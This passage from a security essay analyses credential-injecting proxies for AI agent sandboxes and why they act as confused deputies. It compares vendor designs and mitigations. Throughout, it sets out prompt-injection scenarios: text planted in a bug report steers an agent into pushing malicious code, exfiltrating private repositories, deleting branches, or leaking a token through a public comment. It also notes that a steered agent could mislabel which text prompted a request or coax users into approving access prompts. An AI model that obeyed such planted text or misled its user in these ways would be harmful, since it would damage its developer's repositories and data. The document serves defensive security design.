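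Many proxies don't need the placeholder because they write the Authorization header themselves on every request to a matching host. Cloudflare does this with a function that a developer writes for each host. A placeholder is still useful for programs that won't start without a credential. Docker's *Credentials* describes setting the variable to a value such as "proxy-managed" for this reason.

The two methods should differ when an attacker controls only the address of a request. A tool in the sandbox that fetches a URL from an untrusted document wouldn't normally include the placeholder, so a substituting proxy would forward the request without the token. A proxy that writes the header itself would add the token. The placeholder requirement resembles the protection that the X-Vault-Request header gives Vault's helpers. It has the same limit, since any program that composes its own request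 can read the placeholder and include it.

The proxy decrypts each request before adding the token, so it could use the method, path and body to distinguish reading a file from deleting a repository. The designs below rely mainly on the host name instead.

### LangSmith, Infisical and Anthropic

LangSmith is a service from LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Its proxy runs outside the sandbox and intercepts traffic at the network level, so it doesn't depend on programs being configured to use it. Loganathan (2026) says in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* that keeping keys out of the sandbox reduces the damage from prompt injection, malicious packages, accidental logging and model mistakes.

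Operators can make a LangSmith rule depend on the path or a header as well as the host. Loganathan's example rule adds a GitHub token to requests to /user and to paths under /repos/. This excludes some of GitHub's functions, but GitHub puts all repositories under /repos/, so the agent can still reach every repository the token covers.

LangSmith's proxy can also sign requests to Amazon Web Services, using either stored keys or a role, which is a set of permissions that Amazon lets the proxy assume. LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* warns that the role's full permissions apply to all supported requests. If an operator connects a storage folder to the sandbox as read-only, the agent can't change it through the file system. But the agent can still call Amazon's storage service directly, and the proxy will sign a write if the role permits it.

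The operator can also configure LangSmith to fetch a credential from the operator's own server when a request arrives. The query to that server identifies the sandbox and, in most cases, the user who created it, so each user's sandbox can get a different token. The query doesn't identify the program inside the sandbox that made the request.

Infisical's Agent Proxy supports both header rewriting and substitution. For substitution, the operator chooses which parts of a request (path, query, headers or body) the proxy searches for the placeholder. Infisical's *Proxied services* calls this choice "the security boundary" and says the host patterns are only for routing. Infisical has deprecated Agent Proxy in favour of Agent Vault, but existing services still work.

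Each agent on a shared Infisical Agent Proxy gets a short-lived token that identifies it to the proxy. This token can leak, although Infisical says the agent never saw the key, "so there is nothing to leak". Infisical's *Security & Architecture* states that a leaked token can't fetch any secret and can only route traffic through the services the agent could already reach. But those services add real credentials, so anyone who has the token and can connect to the proxy can make requests with those credentials. Infisical tells operators to keep the proxy on a private network because anyone could abuse a public one as a relay.

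Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, groups credentials into vaults, one for each end user. (These are unrelated to HashiCorp's Vault.) When a program expects a key in an environment variable, the service gives the sandbox a placeholder and substitutes the real key as the request leaves. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says the real key "only goes where you've approved", since the operator can list the hosts that may receive it.

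Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes two ways an operator can restrict these substitutions, by host and by location in the request (headers or body). Neither restriction depends on the method or path. If the operator doesn't restrict the location, substitution happens in both the headers and the body.

Substitution in the body can expose the key. Suppose an operator stores a GitHub token with substitution enabled in both headers and body, and an attacker plants text instructing the agent to post a public comment containing the placeholder. Because the comment travels in the request body, the proxy would replace the placeholder with the real token, and GitHub would publish it. GitHub is on the list of permitted hosts, so the list wouldn't prevent this. Anthropic doesn't describe this attack, but it follows from how the company says substitution works. Anthropic does warn that agents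 often assemble request bodies from the content they are working with, and it describes header-only substitution as the narrower choice.

Replies can also contain usable credentials, because Anthropic's proxy changes only outgoing requests. Some programs exchange a stored secret for a temporary session token, and that token arrives in the sandbox unredacted, so an attacker could copy it. Anthropic tells operators to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. A caller of Vault Agent can similarly create a new token through it.

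ZenML's *Credential proxy* describes the problems this arrangement leaves unsolved more openly than the other documents do. In its demonstration, an agent in one container reads a page from a private wiki in another, through a proxy in a third. The agent's curl command contains no wiki token, but the proxy's log shows that it added an Authorization header, and the wiki's log shows that the token arrived and the request succeeded. If the agent contacts the wiki directly, it gets a 401 "Unauthorized" error.

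The agent's container does hold a token for the proxy, valid for one run. ZenML says a prompt-injected agent could read this token and call the proxy directly. That wouldn't reveal the wiki token, but the per-run token doesn't limit which requests the agent may send. Every call to a permitted host gets the real credential, "whatever the path or method".

With the proxy in place, a line planted in a wiki page can no longer make the agent leak the wiki token. If the token also allowed editing, a planted line telling the agent to delete the wiki's other pages would still work, because the proxy would add the token to each delete request.

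### One task and 40 repositories

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in one repository. The agent uses the developer's GitHub token, which can write to 40 repositories. An outsider has planted instructions in the bug report, and the agent reads and follows them.

The table compares what the outsider can do when the token is in the sandbox with what they can do when a proxy holds the token and adds it to every request to GitHub.

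| | Token in the sandbox | Token at the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the task needs | 1 | 1 |
| Repositories the outsider can change during the session | 40 | 40 |
| Repositories the outsider can change after the session | 40, until the token expires or someone revokes it | None |
| Where the requests can come from | Any machine, once the outsider has a copy | The sandbox |

The proxy doesn't change how many repositories are at risk during the session. With or without it, 40 are at risk, and the task needs only one of them.

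The proxy's benefit comes after the session ends, and it can be large. If a session lasts two hours and its token lasts 30 days, an outsider who copies the token at the start has access to 40 repositories for 720 hours, or 28,800 repository-hours. Access through the proxy ends with the session, which limits the exposure to 80 repository-hours, a reduction by a factor of 360.

Shorter-lived tokens reduce that advantage. A stolen token that expires after an hour gives the thief at most 40 repository-hours. If a proxy renews its credentials, as Infisical's does with the temporary ones it generates, a caller behind it keeps access for the full two hours.

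Exposure time is also a poor measure of harm when a single request can cause it. An outsider who steers the agent into pushing malicious code to another repository needs only a few seconds. The code stays there after the session, and other developers may run it. If the token also permits adding access keys to a repository, one request through the proxy could give the outsider their own key, and the "None" in the table would be wrong.

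Instead of changing the repositories, the outsider could get the agent to fetch private source code through the proxy and send it elsewhere. By default, LangSmith lets some customers' sandboxes reach any public host name. It restricts other customers' sandboxes to a list of approved hosts, but that list includes GitHub, where the agent could paste the code into a public comment.

### From the sidecar to the sandbox

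The argument that a proxy of this kind can be a confused deputy has four premises:

1. The proxy adds the credential to any request that comes from the sandbox and matches its rules.
2. Several parties can cause such a request: the agent, the tools it runs, the packages it installs and the people who wrote the text it reads.
3. The proxy can't tell which of these parties caused a request.
4. Nobody meant all of them to have everything the credential allows.

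If all four are true, each party can use the credential's full authority at the matching hosts, and the proxy is a confused deputy for every party that was meant to have less access.

The makers' documentation directly supports the premise about matching requests. LangSmith's path rules narrow that premise but don't refute it, because every request that matches a rule still gets the same credential.

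A package's installation script is a running program, so it can connect to the proxy without the agent's involvement. It normally runs under the same account as the agent that installed the package, with the same environment variables, including the placeholder. Someone who plants an instruction has no program in the sandbox and depends on the agent to make the request.

Kenneth Hartman, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that the agent is the confused deputy, because someone else's text can redirect the access it was given. That is right for prompt injection, where the agent is in the position of the shop with the picture import and the proxy is a second deputy behind it. It doesn't fit the malicious package, which the proxy would serve even if the agent's model resisted every prompt injection.

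Infisical's shared proxy, ZenML's per-run token and LangSmith's query to the operator's server all identify the sandbox or the agent's session, but not what inside the sandbox caused a request. A Unix socket would let the proxy distinguish the packages' requests from the agent's only if the operator ran them under different accounts. The proxy still couldn't distinguish requests caused by the developer's instructions from those caused by planted ones, since the same agent process carries out both.

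*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security-tool vendor Semgrep, describes a related problem in agents connected to several services through MCP. The agent accumulates the ambient authority of all of them, so text planted in an email can set off a shell command. Nothing records that the request came from the email and should therefore be limited to email tools.

The premise about what people intended depends on the deployment. In the GitHub example, the developer wanted the agent to write to one repository. A package that formats source code and a stranger who reports a bug don't need to write to any repository through GitHub, but they and the agent can all reach 40.

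The sidecar cases make the mechanism credible. An agent's proxy serves whatever runs in the sandbox, just as a shared Vault Proxy serves any local program. Contour's flaw is fairly close to prompt injection, because a name that someone else wrote redirected Envoy's own access.

These sources are weak evidence about how often this happens. HashiCorp cites no incident, the advisories on Contour, Envoy Gateway and Cilium don't give a number of victims, and NCC Group's consultants demonstrated only read access. Advisories also concentrate on faults that developers can fix, so they would tend to miss the misuse of a proxy that works as documented.

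Even a reliable rate of misuse for sidecars wouldn't apply to agents. An attacker has to run code in the pod or find a flaw in the shop to misuse the shop's proxy, but may be able to misuse an agent's proxy just by writing a bug report that the agent reads. That suggests a higher rate for agents, but the makers' documentation gives no measurement of it.

Such misuse should be at least partly measurable. According to Infisical, Agent Vault records the method, host and path of every request it handles. A researcher with these logs could count the sessions in which an agent wrote to a repository unrelated to its task. The count would miss any misuse within the right repository, and the researcher would have to distinguish the effects of injected instructions from the model's ordinary mistakes.

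### One sandbox as one application

One could object that agent sandboxes already meet HashiCorp's condition of one proxy per application. The operator starts a sandbox for one agent, often for one task, and the proxy serves nothing else. Istio similarly assumes that everything in a pod is a single principal.

Infisical applies this reasoning to its local proxy, which runs on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions. Infisical's *Local Agent Proxy* includes a curl command that sends only a placeholder, yet "GitHub still answers as you". The company argues that a permission boundary "between you and yourself would be theater", because the developer could already read the secrets. The operating system's sandbox provides the boundary that matters by blocking the agent from reading the developer's stored credentials and from reaching the network except through the proxy.

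The reasoning works if the agent does only what the developer wants, but Infisical built the sandbox because the agent might not. Its design treats the agent as a separate party when the agent tries to read the token and as the developer when the agent uses it. That makes sense for a developer who mainly fears theft. But it doesn't show that the sandbox contains a single principal, because a planted instruction comes from someone other than the developer.

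HashiCorp's advice concerns programs that each have their own job and run code someone chose in advance. The operator of a web shop, for example, knows roughly what the shop will request. An agent may install a package mid-session that nobody at the company has heard of, and that package can use the same proxy. Giving each agent its own sandbox separates agents from each other, but everything inside a sandbox still shares the credential.

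When several agents work in one session of Anthropic's Managed Agents, the vault's credentials apply to every thread. Infisical warns that an identity shared by agents with different needs has to cover all of those needs, so a compromised agent exposes all of that access, and the logs don't show which agent acted. Applications A and B behind one Vault Proxy are in the same situation.

The objection holds in some cases. If a sandbox runs one short task with packages the operator has already checked, reads nothing an outsider could have written, and uses a credential that covers only that task, it may contain no second principal.

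### Access that the agent needs anyway

Another objection is that the agent is supposed to have this access. Loganathan writes that an agent needs "the effect of the credential", not possession of it. An agent that couldn't write to GitHub couldn't fix the bug, so the proxy is meant to let it write.

That's correct for one of the 40 repositories, but it doesn't justify access to the other 39, which the agent has only because the developer's token covers them.

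A token for a single repository would remove those 39 wherever the operator kept it. Anthropic uses such tokens for Git, the program that developers use to fetch and submit code. The service clones the repository with that repository's own access token and sets up the connection so that the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token. (Anthropic doesn't explain where the token is after that. Git can store a token as part of the repository's address, in a file that any program in the sandbox could read, so this detail matters for theft.)

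Anthropic also argues against relying on narrow tokens alone, because limiting a token "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic presents this as a reason to move tokens out of the sandbox, but the same worry applies to a token held by the proxy. If a capable agent could find a harmful use for a limited token in the sandbox, it could still make most of the same requests through the proxy. Moving the token prevents only the uses that the proxy doesn't offer, such as starting unrestricted sessions from another machine.

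Even a token limited to what the agent needs leaves an attacker some authority to borrow, because the agent needs access that the attacker isn't entitled to. The token can write to 40 repositories and the agent needs only one, so 39 are excess for the agent. The outsider who wrote the bug report was entitled to write to none, so all 40 are excess for the outsider. A single-repository token would still leave one, and the outsider could have the agent add a hidden flaw to the code it was asked to fix.

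Capabilities would leave the same gap because they don't stop an attacker from influencing what a deputy writes, as Rajani and colleagues showed. Akeyless, which also sells secrets management, lists following bad instructions "with otherwise valid permissions" among the risks of prompt injection in *Prompt Injection Protection for AI Agents*, and no way of storing a credential addresses that risk.

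### LiteLLM and the value of hiding the secret

A more practical objection is that real attackers steal credentials, so a proxy that prevents theft provides most of the benefit. The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM is good evidence for this. LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs one interface to many companies' language models. It can also run as a gateway that holds the API keys for those models.

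FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a release that stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages. In an update at 12:30 UTC, it added that version 1.82.7 was also compromised. At 13:03 it reported that someone using the owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion of the problem, that hundreds of bots were spamming the discussion, and that the attackers had probably taken over the maintainer's account. By 20:15 PyPI had withdrawn both versions.

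The malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 was in a file called litellm_init.pth. Python runs code in .pth files whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough for the code to run, even if no program used the package (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). Callum McMahon, who reported the attack, checked a fresh download from PyPI in an isolated container and found the file there. Its first lines launched a second copy of Python to run a disguised script (quoted in Willison, 2026, *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*).

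Willison (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Hack* that Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious LiteLLM versions in the 46 minutes they were available. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, since automated systems may download a package many times. Hartman writes that the attackers took SSH keys, cloud credentials, model API keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. He gives no source for the estimate and is promoting his own design for a credential broker, so the figure may be unreliable.

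An agent could easily have installed one of these versions in its sandbox. If the sandbox held only placeholders, a program that collected environment variables and key files would have sent the attacker strings that were useless outside it. None of these accounts describes such a sandbox during the attack, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one. Hiding the secret probably provides most of the benefit against an attacker who gathers credentials from thousands of machines to use later.

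The proxy protects less against code written with such sandboxes in mind. The malicious file ran as an ordinary program, and any such program in the sandbox can call GitHub through the proxy. It wouldn't need to find out how the proxy works, because on LangSmith, for instance, the proxy adds the credential to any matching request. In the example above, the program could have pushed copies of itself to 40 repositories during the session. FutureSearch reports that the LiteLLM release already spread to clusters as well as copying credentials. Now that makers are moving secrets out of sandboxes, attackers have more reason to write programs that use credentials through the proxy instead of stealing them.

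Hiding the secret also doesn't protect a developer whose agent obeys a planted instruction to delete a branch or publish private code, because the attacker isn't trying to steal the token.

LiteLLM is itself a kind of credential-injecting proxy when run as a gateway, because the operator keeps the model keys there so that other programs don't need them. In version 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the gateway's own server file, so it ran where all the keys were, even though the programs using the gateway may have held none. Infisical advises running its proxy on a separate machine from the agent, which would keep a malicious package in the sandbox away from the keys. That wouldn't help if the proxy itself had installed the malicious package.

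## Ways to limit what a caller can borrow

In the GitHub example, the outsider who planted instructions in the bug report can reach all 40 repositories that the developer's token covers, although the task needs only one. Operators can lower that number in several ways, some of which also restrict what the outsider can do in the remaining repositories.

### A listener and a credential for each principal

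HashiCorp advised running one Vault Proxy per application. An operator can do the same for agents by giving each sandbox its own listener, but this helps only if the listeners use different credentials. If they all use the developer's token, the outsider can still reach 40 repositories. Giving the bug-fixing agent's listener a single-repository token limits the outsider to that repository, where they can still do anything the token permits, such as pushing code or editing other people's bug reports.

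The operator can also divide a single sandbox. An installation script needs to reach a package index but not GitHub. If the operator runs installations under a separate account without access to the listener that adds the GitHub token, a malicious installation script can't reach any repositories.

Anthropic's cloud sessions for its coding agent, Claude Code, also make some credentials available only after setup. Users can store "network secrets", which are keys that a proxy adds to requests after they leave the agent's virtual machine. They can also write a setup script that installs packages before Claude starts. According to Anthropic, the proxy never adds a network secret to the setup script's requests, because Claude Code connects to the proxy only after the script has finished.

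This protection covers the installation but not the installed code. If a setup script had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8, for example, the malicious file would have run again as soon as the agent used Python, this time with the agent's access to the proxy. The agent has to run a package's code to use it, so keeping that access from the code would mean running the code in a second sandbox with no GitHub listener and passing back only the results.

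### Checking the caller with a socket or a token

A more modest measure is to let only the intended sandbox use the proxy. terok, a set of tools for running AI agents in containers, gives each container its own token broker, which is terok's name for a substituting proxy. According to terok's *token_broker*, the broker normally listens on a Unix socket that only its owner's account can open, and terok makes that socket available inside the container. On systems where this doesn't work, the broker listens on a loopback port.

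The socket's permissions don't keep out other programs that the operator runs under the same account. The broker therefore also requires a "phantom token", which serves as both the placeholder and the caller's identification. terok's *prepare / run / cleanup* gives the sequence for a container that the operator starts:

1. The operator runs a command that creates the container's tokens and prints the settings for starting it.
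2. A program in the container sends its phantom token in the Authorization header.
3. The broker looks the token up in an encrypted database on the host, replaces it with the real credential and forwards the request.
4. When the work is finished, the operator runs a cleanup command that revokes the tokens.

A phantom token works for only one task and one provider, as terok's *Vault Integration* explains, so a token for a model company's API shouldn't work for another service. terok treats SSH keys, which developers often use to push code, in a similar way. A program in the container can ask the host to sign with the key but never receives the key itself. If the key gives access to 40 repositories, though, the program can use those signatures to access all 40.

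The broker accepts any valid token in its database and doesn't yet check that the token belongs to the container whose socket it arrived on. The broker has a setting for the container's scope, but terok describes it as informational and reserves it for refusing other containers' tokens later. If one container's phantom token leaked to another, the second container's broker would apparently accept it.

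With terok, a process in another container that has no token can reach none of the 40 repositories. The outsider who wrote the bug report can still reach all 40 through the agent, because an agent that obeys the planted text sends its request from the right container with the right token, and the request passes the check.

Stronger authentication doesn't prevent misuse by an agent that obeys a planted instruction. ZenML recommends replacing its per-run token with mutual TLS, in which the client also proves its identity with a certificate. This can make the caller's identity harder to copy, but the agent is still authorized to use the certificate.

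The developer could require the agent to label each request with the text that prompted it. But the agent would have to identify that text correctly, and the proxy couldn't verify the label. An attacker who can persuade the agent to delete a branch can probably also persuade it to attribute the deletion to the developer.

### Rules on host, method, path and content

A proxy that can't identify who prompted a request can still check what the request would do, but only if it decrypts the traffic, which some proxies don't. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox approves a connection by the host name the client gives. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that code in the sandbox could get around this by domain fronting, in which a client gives a permitted host name and then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection.

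NVIDIA's OpenShell, another sandbox for agents, has a proxy that applies rules to methods and paths. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the policy for GitHub's API permits GET requests, which read data, and denies PUT, POST and DELETE requests, which change it. When Claude Code tries to create a file in a repository, the proxy blocks the request and logs its method, path and host, the policy applied and the reason for the refusal. The proxy also blocks a git push over HTTPS.

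Under that policy the outsider can't change any of the 40 repositories, but the agent can't submit its fix either, so a developer would have to do that by hand. The policy still allows reading, so if the token can read all 40 repositories, the outsider can have the agent collect private code from each of them. The outsider then needs only a permitted host to send it to.

#### Anthropic's git proxy

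A useful rule for the bug fix has to permit one kind of write and refuse the rest. Anthropic's proxy for Claude Code, described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), attempts this. The git client in the sandbox holds a scoped credential that works only at the proxy. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the git operation, for instance to confirm that a push goes only to the configured branch. It then attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the operation.

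With such a check, the outsider could change one branch of one repository. If a developer reviews that branch before merging it, the outsider can only propose changes.

Anthropic no longer says that the proxy limits pushes to the session's current working branch. *Configure cloud environments* and *How we approach security*, both from Anthropic, still said so in mid-2026. By November, Anthropic wrote that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update" and told users to set branch protection rules on GitHub. Anthropic doesn't say whether it changed the proxy or corrected the description.

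The November documentation lists these restrictions:

- The proxy rejects pushes that delete a branch, and pushes of anything other than a branch, such as a tag.
- It serves GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and answers others with a 403 error.
- It rejects all requests to GitHub's GraphQL interface.

If the developer attaches only the repository with the bug, the outsider can use the API on that repository but not on the other 39. It is a little less certain that pushes are limited in the same way. The 2025 post says the proxy checks the destination repository, but the November documentation states the repository limit only for API requests and downloads of source archives. A September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* says a session can access any repository that the connected GitHub account can see, and advises teams to restrict access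 on GitHub itself. These accounts are consistent if the developer can attach any of the 40 repositories and the session can then reach only the attached ones. An operator who relies on that limit should test it by trying to push to a repository that isn't attached.

So the outsider can probably still reach one repository, where they can change any branch that GitHub doesn't protect, including the main one. The rule against deleting branches may not cover GitHub's API, which can also delete branches and create tags, because Anthropic describes that restriction only for pushes.

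Anthropic had a separate rule for routines, Claude Code sessions that run on a schedule or in response to an event without anyone approving each step. In June 2026, *Automate work with routines* described a default that let them push only to branches whose names begin with "claude/". Users could lift the restriction for a repository. This suits the bug fix, since the agent can submit its work but the outsider can't change the main branch directly.

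Path rules work with GitHub's older REST interface because a request's path normally names the repository and its method shows whether it reads or writes. But GraphQL requests all go to one address and describe the action in the body, so a path rule can't distinguish between them. This is probably why Anthropic blocks GraphQL entirely, although it gives no reason. As a result, the agent can't use features that exist only in GraphQL, such as GitHub's current Projects, and some common commands for pull requests and issues fail.

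For services other than GitHub, Anthropic's rules are much coarser. A network secret applies to every request to a listed host, in every session that uses the environment. Adding one also lets sessions reach its hosts even if the environment's access level would otherwise block them.

#### A person who reads the change

Rules on methods and paths can't detect a hidden flaw in submitted code. terok addresses this with a "git gate", a copy of the repository that belongs to one task. The agent fetches from and pushes to the copy, and the operator is responsible for reviewing the changes and forwarding them to the real repository. If the gate is the agent's only route to GitHub, the outsider can't change any of the 40 repositories directly and can affect only one, through flaws the reviewer misses. Reviewing takes the operator time, and forwarding everything unread gives that repository little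 protection.

### Narrowing the credential before the proxy receives it

When limits are enforced by rules at the proxy rather than set on the token itself, GitHub still receives the developer's full token and will accept a write to any of the 40 repositories if the proxy lets it through. Envoy Gateway's path rule failed because of two dots (`..`) in an address, and a similar mistake in an agent's proxy would give the agent access to all 40 repositories again.

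When a token covers only one repository, GitHub enforces the limit, so a mistake in the proxy can't remove it. The caller can still do anything the token permits in that repository. If the token covers code but not settings, an outsider can have the agent push a malicious change but can't have it add an access key for later use.

Some services can limit a credential to part of a repository. Code Storage, which hosts git repositories, lets a developer's program request a repository address that carries its own permissions. In one example, the address permits reading and writing only on branches whose names begin with "agents/". The outsider would then reach one repository and could change only the agents' own branches there. Code Storage permits a write when no rule matches, so the developer has to end the list of rules with one that refuses every other branch. Without that final rule, the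 agent could push to the main branch.

To issue a narrow credential, someone has to decide before the session which repository the task needs. If the task turns out to involve a second repository, it stops until someone issues another token. A program can issue the tokens instead, but it needs authority over all 40 repositories. If it takes the repository's name from an agent that has already read the bug report, the outsider who wrote the report can influence the choice, and the issuing program becomes the confused deputy.

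### Attaching the user's identity

When one agent serves many people, a proxy with a single company-wide credential gives each of them the same access. The proxy can instead attach the credential of whoever started the task. Context, which sells an agent platform, describes such a design in *Agents with zero credentials* (2026). The sandbox holds one key, which expires with the session. The proxy checks this key, decides whether the task may perform the requested action on the resource and, if so, adds the user's token. A customer database, for example, then receives an ordinary request from that user and applies the user's permissions.

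Using each user's identity separates users from one another, which HashiCorp's shared proxy couldn't do. A colleague who can write to three repositories would get an agent that can write only to those three. But the developer in the example can write to 40, so with this limit alone, the outsider could still reach all 40 and take any action the developer could.

GitHub history can also mislead an investigator. Anthropic notes that commits and pull requests made by Claude Code's routines carry the user's GitHub identity, so a change that the outsider provoked would appear under the user's name.

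Context argues that its product limits the damage from prompt injection. In its example, a document contains instructions for the agent to steal a customer list, and the attempt fails because the task's key doesn't authorise a bulk export. The limits on the key provide that protection, and attaching the user's identity adds nothing to it. If the user had asked for a summary of all customers, the key would have to let the agent read the list. Context is describing its own product and reports no tests.

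For a company's internal services, Context's proxy may attach a service account's credential together with a signed statement identifying the user. If the service checks only the service account and ignores the statement, every user gets the service account's access, and the proxy is again a confused deputy.

WorkOS, which sells login and identity software, used to tell customers that they couldn't give an agent fewer permissions than its user has. It withdrew that caveat in October 2026 because one of its products, then in early access, lets an operator set a separate limit on the agent's permissions. The agent gets only the permissions that the user has and the limit allows.

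### Vault's three limits on each request

HashiCorp built a fuller version of the same idea into Vault. Its "agentic IAM" (identity and access management for agents) became generally available with Vault Enterprise 2.1 in September 2026. For an agent acting on a user's behalf, HashiCorp's *What is agentic IAM?* lists three limits:

- the user's own policies;
- a ceiling, the most that the agent may ever do for any user;
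- claims in the session's token that specify what this session may access.

An administrator first registers the agent with Vault and sets its ceiling. The company's login service then issues a signed token that names the user and the agent and contains the claims. The agent sends this token to Vault with every request. According to HashiCorp's *Agent registry*, Vault evaluates the user's policies first, refuses the request at once if they deny it, and otherwise evaluates the ceiling. It ignores the agent's own policies, which apply only when the agent works for itself. The claims can narrow access further but never expand it, according to HashiCorp's *Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)*.

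Vault controls access to secrets, so the GitHub example needs a small change. Suppose Vault stores a separate access key for each of the 40 repositories, and the bug is in repository 7. The developer may read and update all 40 keys. The company's ceiling lets the agent read keys 1 to 10. The session's claims ask for permission to read and update key 7. Writing U for the developer's permissions, C for the ceiling and S for the claims:

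- U contains 80 permissions, two for each key;
- C contains 10, one for each key the agent may read;
- S contains 2.

Vault allows only the permissions in all three sets, U ∩ C ∩ S. Here, the only one is permission to read key 7.

| Request | Developer's policies | Agent's ceiling | Session's claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read key 7 | Allow | Allow | Allow | Vault returns the key |
| Update key 7 | Allow | Deny | Allow | Vault refuses |
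| Read key 8 | Allow | Allow | Deny | Vault refuses |
| Read key 12 | Allow | Deny | Deny | Vault refuses |

If the agent follows the planted instructions and tries to fetch the other 39 keys, Vault denies each attempt. The audit log records both the developer and the agent, whereas with a shared Vault Proxy it would record only the proxy's token.

This result depends on the token's claims. Vault rejects a token without them by default, but HashiCorp lets operators make them optional while they adapt older applications. If the token then has no claims, Vault allows U ∩ C, and the outsider can get ten keys instead of one. Claims still limit the agent if the login service or the developer sets them before the agent reads the bug report. But if the agent can request new claims partway through the task and the login service grants every request, the planted text can lead the agent to get the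 same ten keys, one at a time.

How much a ceiling limits an agent depends on how narrowly it is written. The sample ceiling in HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* includes permission to decrypt data with an application's key. That may suit a tutorial, but a company that copied it for a bug-fixing agent would be allowing something the agent doesn't need.

Vault's check also does not hide the secret. Once Vault returns key 7, the agent has a real key in its sandbox that the outsider could steal. The stolen key would still reach only one repository, but the outsider could keep using it after the session ends. A proxy outside the sandbox could collect the key from Vault and add it to requests itself, which would both limit how the key is used and protect it from theft.

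The proxy would have to pass the session's token to Vault for this to work. A Vault Proxy set to "force" would send its own token instead, so the three-way check would presumably never happen.

### Keeping the controls away from the caller

Each of these limits works only if the caller cannot change the settings behind it. An agent that can edit the proxy's rules can regain all the access the credential allows, which in the example is 40 repositories. The repairs to Envoy's admin port apply here too, but sandboxes have the advantage that the operator can put the proxy and its settings outside the container.

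Anthropic's example of a hardened container has no external network and connects to a proxy on the host only through a Unix socket. The agent can't open the proxy's admin port directly, but it may be able to ask the proxy to do so, since the proxy resolves "localhost" to the host. Contour's Envoy connected to its own admin interface in the same way. The operator therefore needs a rule that makes the proxy refuse local addresses, or an admin socket that the proxy can't forward traffic to.

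terok takes similar care with its SSH signer. The host has a second socket for the operator's own programs, and terok doesn't mount it in the container, because that would bring the host's trust rules into a container.

People can also change the settings at the agent's request. When a command in Claude Code's local sandbox tries to reach a new domain, the proxy asks the user whether to allow it. An agent under the outsider's influence can trigger that prompt after giving a plausible reason for it in the conversation. Anthropic wrote, in explaining why it built the sandbox, that users who constantly click "approve" may stop paying close attention to what they approve.

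### Requests that carry their own authority

Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own permission. The remedies in the table divide fairly clearly by whether they do this. The table's counts are for an outsider whose text the agent obeys.

| Remedy | Repositories the outsider can change | Where the permission comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Separate listener with the developer's token | 40 | The listener that the caller can open |
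| Token or socket that identifies the caller | 40 | The proxy looks up the caller |
| Read-only rules | 0, but the agent can read all the token covers | The proxy judges by method and path |
| Anthropic's git proxy with one attached repository | Probably 1 | The proxy compares the request with the session's list |
| Token for one repository | 1 | The token |
| Developer's identity | 40 | The developer's account |
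| Vault's three limits, with claims for one key | 1 | Policies on the server and claims sent with the request |

Code Storage's address is the closest to a capability, because one string both identifies the repository and grants permission to use it. Vault's claims are somewhat similar. Each one names a path and the permitted operations, and the agent can't alter them because the login service signs them. The user's and agent's policies stay on the server, as an access control list would.

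Attaching the user's identity is more like Tymshare's "switch hats" system call. It works when the request should have the user's authority. In the bug-fixing task, the developer's authority covers 39 repositories that the task doesn't need.

A proxy that filters requests by method and path can only infer their purpose from those details. Like the patches that Hardy rejected, its rules can block legitimate requests, as Anthropic's ban on GraphQL does when an agent needs GitHub's Projects. The rules can still be worth having, because an operator who starts a session for one repository knows its name, whereas the compiler's programmers couldn't foresee which directories would matter.

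None of the remedies gives the outsider's text its own permissions. Hardy's approach would treat the bug report as coming from someone with no right to write anywhere, and the agent would have only that person's rights while acting on the report. The agent's software would have to track which text led to which action, as the influence tracking by Rajani and colleagues does for programs. That is hard with a language model, which reads everything in one sequence.

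### Costs and measurements

A limit that someone else enforces can change without any change to a team's own configuration, so a team should periodically test the limits it depends on. A team that read Anthropic's documentation in July 2026 could have concluded that the proxy protected its main branch, and so left GitHub's branch protection off. By November, according to Anthropic, the proxy offered no such protection.

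Vault's approach also costs money and takes coordination. Agentic IAM requires an appropriate Enterprise licence or HashiCorp's dedicated cloud service. In one tutorial that uses the login service Auth0, HashiCorp specifies an Enterprise plan because lower plans don't support the claims. Someone also has to write a ceiling for each agent and update it as the agent's tasks change.

Some harmful requests pass every rule because they look like useful ones. A push that adds a hidden flaw uses the same method, path, token and branch as one that fixes a bug. Comments are a less obvious case. Claude Code can watch a pull request and reply to reviewers from the user's GitHub account, and Anthropic warns that some repositories run automated jobs in response to comments, including jobs that deploy infrastructure. If the outsider can get the agent to post the right words in the one permitted repository,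 the comment may start a job with far wider permissions than the agent's. The job then acts for the outsider with its own authority, and the agent's proxy has no part in it after forwarding the comment.

There are few measurements of how well these limits work. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure measures convenience, and it covers the local sandbox's limits on files and network access. Fewer prompts might lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they did, or how many planted instructions the sandbox stopped. terok, HashiCorp and Context explain how their limits work but don't report how often those limits stop attacks or block legitimate tasks. Both rates matter, because a proxy could stop every attack by refusing every request, which would also block all legitimate work.
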